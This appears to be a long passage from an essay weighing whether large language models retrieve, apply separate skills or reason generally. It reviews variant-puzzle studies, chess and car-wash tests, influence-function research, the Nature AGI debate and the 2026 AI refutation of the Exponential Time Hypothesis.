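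Compiled reasoning sounds a lot like skill. A child who works through hundreds of long divisions, with a teacher marking each one, also learns to produce the right steps without rediscovering why they work. To distinguish his view from the separate-skills account, Kambhampati needs to name something that his kind of retrieval cannot do. He suggests that training sets a limit, which he calls the inference horizon, on how long a chain of steps a model can follow. If models merely imitate chains of steps, success should collapse beyond that length, whereas if they have learned the procedure, it should decline more gradually as occasional slips add up.

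The text a model writes while it works is an unreliable guide to which explanation is right. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text and found that performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. In a separate study, which tested open models on mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. The same caution applies to Gemini's planning notes, since a model might use a familiar structure without naming it.

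### Tracing answers back to training data

Another approach is to look for the documents that an answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much a model's output would change without a particular training document. Retraining the model once for every document would measure this directly, but it would take far too much computation.

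The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response. The 500 documents that most influenced each response contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They contained the answer for two of the mathematical questions with the smaller model and none with the larger, although some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

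The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show how to do the calculation. For each of the twenty slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included an explanation, in code or formulas, of how to find a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval" and closer to a strategy that draws on procedures.

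This is good evidence against recalled answers. It is weaker evidence against templates, because a model could learn a template from a worked slope problem with other numbers. It also doesn't show general reasoning. Documents rarely had similar influence on different kinds of mathematical question, which fits separate skills at least as well. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data and left out the later stage of training. They acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents the sample missed, though they think this unlikely for sums this simple.

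In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later tested influence functions on small models they had trained with and without the documents that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew where each model had learned it. The top-ranked documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. An answer's absence from the top 500 documents is therefore weaker evidence against retrieval than it first appeared. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

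Some evidence also suggests that procedures learned on one kind of data help with others. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on abstract procedural data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved later learning in several of these areas. A strict separate-skills account would predict less carry-over, but the result is far from showing that one ability explains most successes.

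### The exchange in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI already has general intelligence at a human level. They look for abilities in many fields and strong performance within them, but don't require perfection or a human-like mind. Johnson's article for the University of California describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two.

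Much of their case is about method. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. "The same applies to artificial systems", they write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort new ones. The critics say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. They also cite a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold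 judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The critics say AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly reflect rapid search and recombination of existing techniques.

The news study is the strongest of these points because it shows when the difference in process changes the behaviour. The pigeon example is weaker, since sorting new photographs correctly is a narrow kind of generalization, which suggests separate skills more than retrieval. The remark about Erdős problems uses "retrieval" in its loosest sense, which would also cover much of human mathematics.

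Chen and colleagues' evidence is also inconclusive, because the expert results they list in many fields could come from one broad ability or from many trained skills.

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an extreme version of the objection about process. He argues that a large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible typed input, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but thinks this is irrelevant to what intelligence is. He is right that good answers can't define intelligence, but size matters a great deal for explaining how an actual model works. GPT-3, for example, had far fewer weights than the 15 puzzle alone has solvable positions. Maudlin also argues, reasonably, that a system's origin counts as evidence, which is why studies of training data matter to the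 dispute.

### Having an ability and showing it

Test scores are also indirect evidence of what a model can do. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the language.

For example, in July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. It changed two settings in the harness, the software that connects the model to the benchmark's games, so that the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as that history grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels.

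GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% also came from ARC Prize's standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, so the lower score did not show that it was incapable of working out the games. A system that needs outside software to keep track of its own thoughts may be missing something important, but poor record-keeping is a different defect from an inability to handle anything new.

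A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may instead have misread an image or lost track of its notes. The evidence is stronger if the model keeps failing across rewordings, repeated attempts and generous settings.

One success may prove little as well. Kambhampati's example is the job interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" When the question was new, the answer might have revealed how a candidate thinks, but a good answer now probably shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. He also warns of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. Similarly, someone who knows the answer helps a model reach it by telling it to try again until it is right.

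Still, luck and hints can't explain every success. Corrêa and colleagues report valid plans of more than 200 steps for newly written problems, and luck could not plausibly produce a plan that long. Success on a hard, new problem can establish that an ability exists, but it is much harder to establish from a failure that the ability is missing.

### Where the predictions differ

In the table, retrieval means only recalling answers and filling in templates. A broader definition that included recombination would fit almost any result, making it hard to compare with the other accounts.

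| Evidence | Retrieval | Separate skills | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty | Much better on familiar ones | Similar within a trained skill, much worse outside it | Similar, with some advantage for familiar ones |
| A known kind of problem in disguise | Large drop | Small drop if the model has the underlying skill | Small drop |
| Problems that nobody has solved | Almost no successes | Some successes in heavily trained fields | Some successes, even in fields with little special training |
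| Scores across different fields | Improve where developers add similar material | Improve where developers train the skill | Improve together, even where nobody trained |
| Newer models | Known failures disappear but fresh examples still work | Whole kinds of failure disappear after targeted training | Failures shrink across the board |

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems depends on their being equally difficult. Common problems are often easier, and people also do better on familiar material. Renamed planning problems are useful because the names make no difference to conventional planning software, which shows that renaming has not made the logic harder.

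As models have improved, their results on disguised planning problems have become steadily harder to explain as retrieval. The results don't favour general reasoning over separate skills, however, because a program can check every answer in planning and developers can train models for it. Solving an open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would also count against retrieval, because the training data couldn't have contained a proof. But it wouldn't favour general reasoning over separate skills either, because mathematics is among the fields where developers train models hardest.

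Correlations between fields seem to be a better way to separate those two accounts, but if a company trains its next model harder in every field at once, all the scores will rise together even if the underlying skills are unrelated. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one, in which the scores rise together because of a shared ability. A large improvement in a field that developers had neglected would be the most informative evidence. Clock reading is a small example of the opposite, since extra training helped with familiar styles of clock but not with distorted ones.

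### How far should one observation move us?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. What matters is how much more probable an observation is under one account than under its rivals. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether retrieval, in the narrower sense, explains a particular model's success. If an observation has probability *p* when the retrieval account is right and *q* when it is wrong, then:

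belief in retrieval afterwards = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each row starts from even odds. All rows concern the same model, because a failure by a 2023 model is weak evidence about one released in 2026.

| Observation | Probability if retrieval is right | Probability if it is wrong | Belief in retrieval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some striking failures | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
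| Fails an edited classic puzzle but solves its disguised twin | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Solves a problem nobody had solved | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% |

Striking failures barely help distinguish between the three accounts, even though they dominate public argument about AI. Any model will produce some if enough people look for them, so they are nearly as likely under one account as under another.

Failure on an edited version of a classic puzzle is more informative when the model can solve a problem with the same logic and a different story. The model can evidently handle the logic, so the familiar wording probably triggered the answer to the original puzzle. The figure of 0.8 is on the high side for the retrieval account, though, because the model also had to solve the problem with the different story, where it had no famous original to copy. With 0.4 in place of 0.8, belief in retrieval would rise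 only to 57%.

Solving an open problem has the largest effect, but separate skills and general reasoning share the remaining 94%. If all three observations were true of one model and were independent of each other given either account, belief in retrieval would be about 17%.

The result also depends on what "retrieval" means. Someone who counts recombining procedures as retrieval might give a retrieval system a 0.2 chance of solving an open problem, instead of 0.02. The same success would then lower their belief in retrieval only to 40%. They could still call the model a retrieval system with some justification, but they could no longer infer that it would fail in new situations.

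## Failures on simple variants of familiar problems

If a model answers a famous problem by recalling the solution, as the retrieval account holds, it should go wrong when someone changes the problem but leaves most of the wording alone. An experiment that checks this is called a variant test, and two well-known ones appeared in 2024. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in a standard collection of school mathematics questions or added irrelevant information. Either change lowered the scores of common models. In "Alice in Wonderland", Nezhurina and colleagues told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is a sister too, but leading models of the time often got it wrong.

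Such failures are hard to interpret. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant sentence can confuse any reader. A better test would make the problem easier, so that added difficulty could not explain a lower score.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles from the internet and edited each one by hand, changing as little text as possible, to make the answer obvious. They call the edited versions unpuzzles.

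One of the original puzzles has 100 closed lockers and 100 people who walk past them in turn. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

Another puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to be maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero too. That is possible only if the difference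 starts as a multiple of three, and the same goes for the other colours. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of three, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings the whole island is maroon. OpenAI's o1 instead worked through an argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes. That answer is right, but failing to rule out an all-maroon island doesn't prove that one is possible, and o1 never described the simple pairing that does. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started with remainders and got the answer wrong.

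For 64 of the unpuzzles, the team added a context-shifted version, with the same logic but a different story and vocabulary. In one of these, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and a dash means the model was not in that part of the study.

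| Model | 97 originals | 97 unpuzzles | 64 originals | 64 unpuzzles | 64 context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
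| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 6 of the 97 originals but about 18 of the 64, so the two parts of the table must be based on different answers or different marking. Comparisons are safe only within each part. On the full set, every model scored lower on the easy version than on the original, by 13 points for o3 and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

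The context-shifted versions help show whether the models failed the unpuzzles because they recognized the original puzzles or because they can't manage even simple logic. The football question needs the same step as the chameleon question, and all nine models scored higher, by 11 points on average, once the wording no longer resembled the original. So the models failed some unpuzzles because they recognized the puzzle, even though they could handle the logic.

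The team's choice of questions probably exaggerates the effect. Anyone writing an unpuzzle was told to check that large models still got it wrong and, if not, to try another edit. The team kept a context-shifted version only if the model that wrote it, either o1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, could also solve it. The other seven models still gained 10 points on average, but a question that one model can solve is probably easier for the others too. With only 64 questions, o3's gain of 5 points is about three more correct answers.

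Changing the story also restored only part of the accuracy that most models had lost on the edited puzzles. o1 fell from 77% on the originals to 50% on the unpuzzles and recovered only to 59% on the context-shifted versions, which were supposed to be just as obvious. Familiar wording can't explain the remaining mistakes. Some may come from unclear questions, and Malek and colleagues also noticed that models tend to overthink easy problems.

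Four people then read the models' answers to the full set, looking for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. o1 got 39 of the 97 unpuzzles wrong, and 32 of those wrong answers contained such assumptions or steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 wrong, and 30 of those contained them. About a fifth of the time, each model gave essentially the original solution, which was wrong for the unpuzzle.

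The clearest case is the Linda problem. The original describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 recited the textbook explanation for the original problem and wrongly chose bank teller.

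### Misprints and trick questions

More charitably, some of these answers may come from models assuming that the question contains a mistake. In one unpuzzle, the solver is told that all twelve coins are counterfeit and must identify the counterfeits with three weighings. Anyone who knows the original, in which one coin is fake, would suspect a misprint and might answer the question the writer seemed to intend. A model might do the same, because developers train chatbots to work out what users mean.

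The context-shifted versions can't show whether a model is copying a memorized solution or correcting a supposed misprint. A new story hides the famous original, so the model should improve in either case. The wording of the answers is better evidence. Someone who suspects a misprint would normally mention it, but o1 set out the "classic form" of the Linda problem and answered that, without telling the user that their question was different.

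People also get altered versions of familiar questions wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. So a model that fails on an altered question may be making a mistake that a general reasoner could also make.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *PHANTOM RECALL*, using 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The researchers report that people did better, and that the models often gave the stock solution to puzzles it no longer fitted.

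Some of the variants are so odd that a wrong answer may show only that the model did not recognize the question as a joke. In one, a man on a hot, rainy day calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet". The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the hot day rules that out. A multiple-choice version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The intended answer is evidently that the dog is bald, and so has no fur to get wet.

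Phantom Recall also tested a prompt that told five smaller open models not to make assumptions about missing information, along with other prohibitions. This raised their scores by 5 to 10 points. The prompt should have helped more if charitable guessing were the main problem, though small models may not follow it well. Phantom Recall has no context-shifted versions, so on its own it can't show how many of the failures came from models recognizing the original.

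### When a task is merely long

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, from June 2025, is probably the best-known study in this debate, and Bouchard relied on it to argue that AGI is far off. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* reports that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one.

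Any solver that occasionally slips will do worse on a longer task, even if it has memorized nothing and understands the method. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution takes 127 moves with seven discs and 255 with eight. If a model gets through 127 moves 80% of the time, and its slips are independent, it should get through 255 about 64% of the time. A fall to almost zero is much steeper, and looks like the collapse Kambhampati expects when a task needs longer reasoning than a model has learned to imitate.

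But the experiment had faults that could produce the same collapse. Critics, including Lawrence Chan on LessWrong, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that Apple may have ignored the limit on how much text a model can write. A model will fail every puzzle whose solution is too long to write out within that limit, even if its method is correct. One published reply started as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate.

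Marcus admits that many people also fail with eight discs, but he argues that we built computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, so an AGI should do them at least as well as ordinary software. That is a fair demand for a product, but it doesn't help decide whether models retrieve or reason. Apple's finding that the models did no better when given the algorithm is more troubling, although a limit on output length would affect that experiment too.

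Malek and colleagues saw the same kind of decline on randomly generated tasks, which have no famous original. In one task, the model had to pick which of four assignments of true and false made a logical formula true. o1 answered every question correctly when the formula had up to four layers of nesting, 73% with up to eight layers, and 35% with up to twelve. Guessing would score 25%. The rules were the same at every depth. The team blames slips that add up, details lost in long text, and guessing instead of calculating. Recall of a memorized answer can't explain these failures, so they support the first premise of the reassuring argument but not the second.

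### Familiar and unfamiliar chess

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is without relying on famous puzzles. The rules never change, and a chess program can judge any move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the most familiar set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the middle set, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal opening position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the least familiar set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

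They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,000. Illegal moves also counted as 1,000. The table shows how much the average loss fell from one GPT model to the next and when GPT-5 had more time to reason, and how often two newer models proposed illegal moves.

| Positions | Fall in loss, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Fall in loss, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Fall in loss, GPT-5 with more reasoning | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 |
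|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in play | 71% | 70% | 77% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 35% | 11% | 85% | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Randomly placed | 9% | 6% | 65% | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Newer models improved at every level of familiarity, but least in the random positions. The improvement from one generation to the next shrank most in the middle set, from 35% to 11%. Progress in the random positions looks so slow partly because the GPT models made illegal moves in at least 70% of them, and each illegal move received the maximum penalty, which obscures any improvement in the legal moves.

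Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. The rules are the same in a random position, so a player who had really learned them should still follow them, even if the position is harder to play well. The illegal moves therefore count against the general-reasoning account, at least for models answering with little or no reasoning. But the researchers did not match the positions for the number of legal moves, so avoiding illegal ones may be harder in some than in others. They also counted badly written moves as illegal. Claude Opus produced these in 14.4% of its answers, and they made up nearly half of its moves counted as illegal. The overall pattern still held when the researchers read the moves in a different notation.

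The results for reasoning can be interpreted in more than one way. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each extra thousand tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one) brought a smaller percentage gain in the unfamiliar positions. But more reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move from about 850 to 299 in the randomly placed positions, where old games offer little help, and from about 51 to 12 in the familiar ones. Better recall alone probably can't explain the removal of two-thirds of the loss on boards that no one has ever played. GPT-5 still played those boards poorly, losing the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move on average.

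### How a gap forms in a small model

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-5 trained on, so the chess study had to estimate how familiar each position was. Bhatia knew what his small 15-puzzle model trained on because he made the data himself, using a conventional program to solve a million random starting positions.

The trained model solved 99.9% of new random positions, which it could not have memorized. On 2,996 of 3,000 test puzzles, it played exactly the moves the program would have played.

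Bhatia next gave the model a puzzle that needed one move. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. When given a puzzle that was already solved, it also kept making moves until one was illegal. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The training data explains this. Random positions are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would probably contain none. Bhatia's chart of accuracy against difficulty shows nearly perfect play where training positions were plentiful and a steep drop among the easy positions, which a person learning the puzzle would master first.

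Every solution in the training data passed through a position one move from the end, but that position appeared only as the result of a long string of moves, never as a board written out at the start. The model's knowledge of the position was tied to the form in which it had appeared.

This complicates the argument from simple failures, because the model failed a one-move puzzle even though it had not memorized its successes. It had a method that worked on almost all of ten trillion positions but did not extend to the easiest ones. That fits the separate-skills account better than the retrieval account, although a small model trained on a single puzzle can't show which account fits a large model trained on much of the internet.

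### The car wash

In February 2026 a new trick question spread on social media. A user wants to get their car washed, says the car wash is only 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by the AI company Opper, put the question to each model repeatedly. Only five models answered correctly every time, and GPT-5 got it right in seven tries out of ten. Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had 10,000 people answer the same question. 71.5% of them correctly said drive, which is about the same as GPT-5's success rate.

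The car wash question has no famous original for a model to copy. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on it at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with those for an ordinary trip to a coffee shop. In both cases, the models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way. The need to bring the car should have ruled out walking, but it only shifted the balance towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving at every distance, but it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

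This looks a lot like filling in a template. The question resembles many others about whether to walk or drive, where the answer depends on distance, and the models treat it as one of them. A model can also answer correctly just because it tends to recommend driving, so Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two, with an unstated requirement that applies in only one version. A model that understands should recommend driving to the car wash to wash the car but walking there to buy a gift card. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the option that the requirement calls for.

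| | When the requirement applies (should be high) | When it does not (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models were close to the human level on these questions in July 2026. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on 18% of the requirements that did not apply. Questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

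In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 new traps of this kind, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. The researchers kept rewriting the questions until a strong model failed them, so these scores don't show how often a user would meet such a failure.

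Models often fail these questions even though they know the relevant fact. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked about the fact directly, the models often answered correctly. Some even noticed the trap while responding to the original task but went along with the request anyway. A model can have an ability without showing it, and the surrounding text can strongly affect whether it does. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly in 20 tries, but did so 85% of the time with a prompt that made it state the goal first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same kind of prompt, but only between 0% and 30% of the time when the prompt was placed within a commercial product's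 long instructions.

Wu and colleagues think that simple prompts can close most of the gap, but their questions are all traps, so a prompt that just made a model treat every question as a trap would score well. Li and colleagues checked for this with their pairs, and the prompt clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two versions apart in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it no better at identifying real requirements and slightly more likely to act on imaginary ones.

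### Better reasoning, or a familiar trick?

The car wash question is now too well known to be much use as a test. Opper published an answer in which Sonar Pro, a model that can search the web, recommended driving and cited the "AI car wash test". In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 also recommended driving, and gave the right reason. Nobody can tell from that one answer whether the model worked the problem out or the question was in its training data.

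The test questions' fame is a less convincing explanation for the progress on unpuzzles and Phantom Recall, because the models in those studies came out before the questions did. On Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The gap may come from o3's reasoning, but the two models differ in other ways too. Altered versions of classic puzzles had also been circulating online for some time, so developers could have trained on that kind of trick without having these particular questions. And reasoning doesn't always help. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 36% of the 64 unpuzzles right, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash got 53%.

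The chess study comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning because it tested the same GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The higher level removed most of the loss in all three sets of positions. A model can't have learned the answers to boards that the researchers had just generated at random, so reasoning accounts for at least part of the improvement on unfamiliar problems.

Newly written traps still often work, but somewhat less often on newer models, which suggests that companies are not only patching famous failures. On the traps that Wu and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, but even the best models of November 2026 did noticeably worse on Humanity's First Exam when they also had to get a question's close variants right.

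## Solutions to problems that had no known answer

A variant test shows what a model does when the answer it remembers is wrong. An unsolved problem has no answer to remember, so a model that could only recall answers would never solve one. Solving one is therefore the strongest possible evidence against the retrieval account, and models solved hundreds in 2026. Failures mean little, because mathematicians often fail at open problems too.

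### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the most surprising successes involved a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes it using a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches makes all the rules hold. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have 1,024 and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

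Researchers knew ways to avoid trying every setting, but the time they took still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it always would. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n switches needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Even if c were only 0.01, this minimum would double with every hundred extra switches.

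Many other results came to depend on this conjecture. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives several examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One concerns finding k people who all know each other in a large network. If ETH is true, no algorithm can do much better than checking every group of k people. So the training data contained no refutation of ETH and a large literature that took it as a working assumption. A model that followed the pattern of that literature would have written another paper that assumed ETH.

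On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic then released a refutation by one of its own models. To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm must eventually beat 2^(cn) for every positive c, however small. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly this many steps, where C is a fixed number:

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

As a fraction of n, the exponent shrinks very slowly, but it eventually falls below any c. If we ignore C and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million switches, 0.66n for 2^100 switches and 0.02n for 2^1,000,000 switches. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

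The result is a discovery about the limits of computation, and nobody will use it to solve actual puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), which is more than any computer could store. The result also gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

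### Who did the work, and who checked it

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in a run that produced 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper is labeled as one that humans understand "some parts" of. People presumably chose the problem, and choosing a good problem is part of research, but they could hardly have supplied the main idea of a proof they only partly understand.

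Both companies also produced proofs in Lean. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, explains that the usual worry about a Lean proof is that somebody has translated the theorem into code wrongly, so the computer checks a different statement from the intended one. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct. The bound in the formal statement is slightly weaker than the printed one, but still low enough to refute ETH.

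Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) criticizes the other proof, Anthropic's Lean proof, because Claude models wrote it, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI also compared it with the printed version. The printed version therefore deserves a careful reading, but this criticism gives little reason to doubt that ETH is false, because Lean checks each step mechanically, whoever wrote it.

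People have since worked through the argument too. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. 许 reports that they took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

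### How close it was to earlier work

The 92 works cited in Anthropic's paper come from some distant parts of mathematics. Several, by Impagliazzo, Paturi and their colleagues, are about 3-SAT and related problems. Others are about tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. In 2024 Björklund and Kaski showed that a well-known conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the difficulty of a covering problem could not both be true, so specialists already knew that tensors had some bearing on how hard such problems are. At least three of the cited works are about the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system rarely mentioned in discussions of logic puzzles.

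A month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page refutation that they call "elementary and self-contained", according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions, but they credit the main ideas to themselves. Their paper suggests that refuting ETH never required a large new theory. It doesn't show that the refutation was easy to find, since Mazor and Pass already knew ETH was false and had several proofs to learn from. Experts without those advantages had missed it for 27 years.

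Anthropic describes the two companies' discoveries as independent and concurrent, which suggests that the necessary ingredients were already available by 2026. People often make the same discovery independently for this reason, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

### Yang–Mills and Riemann

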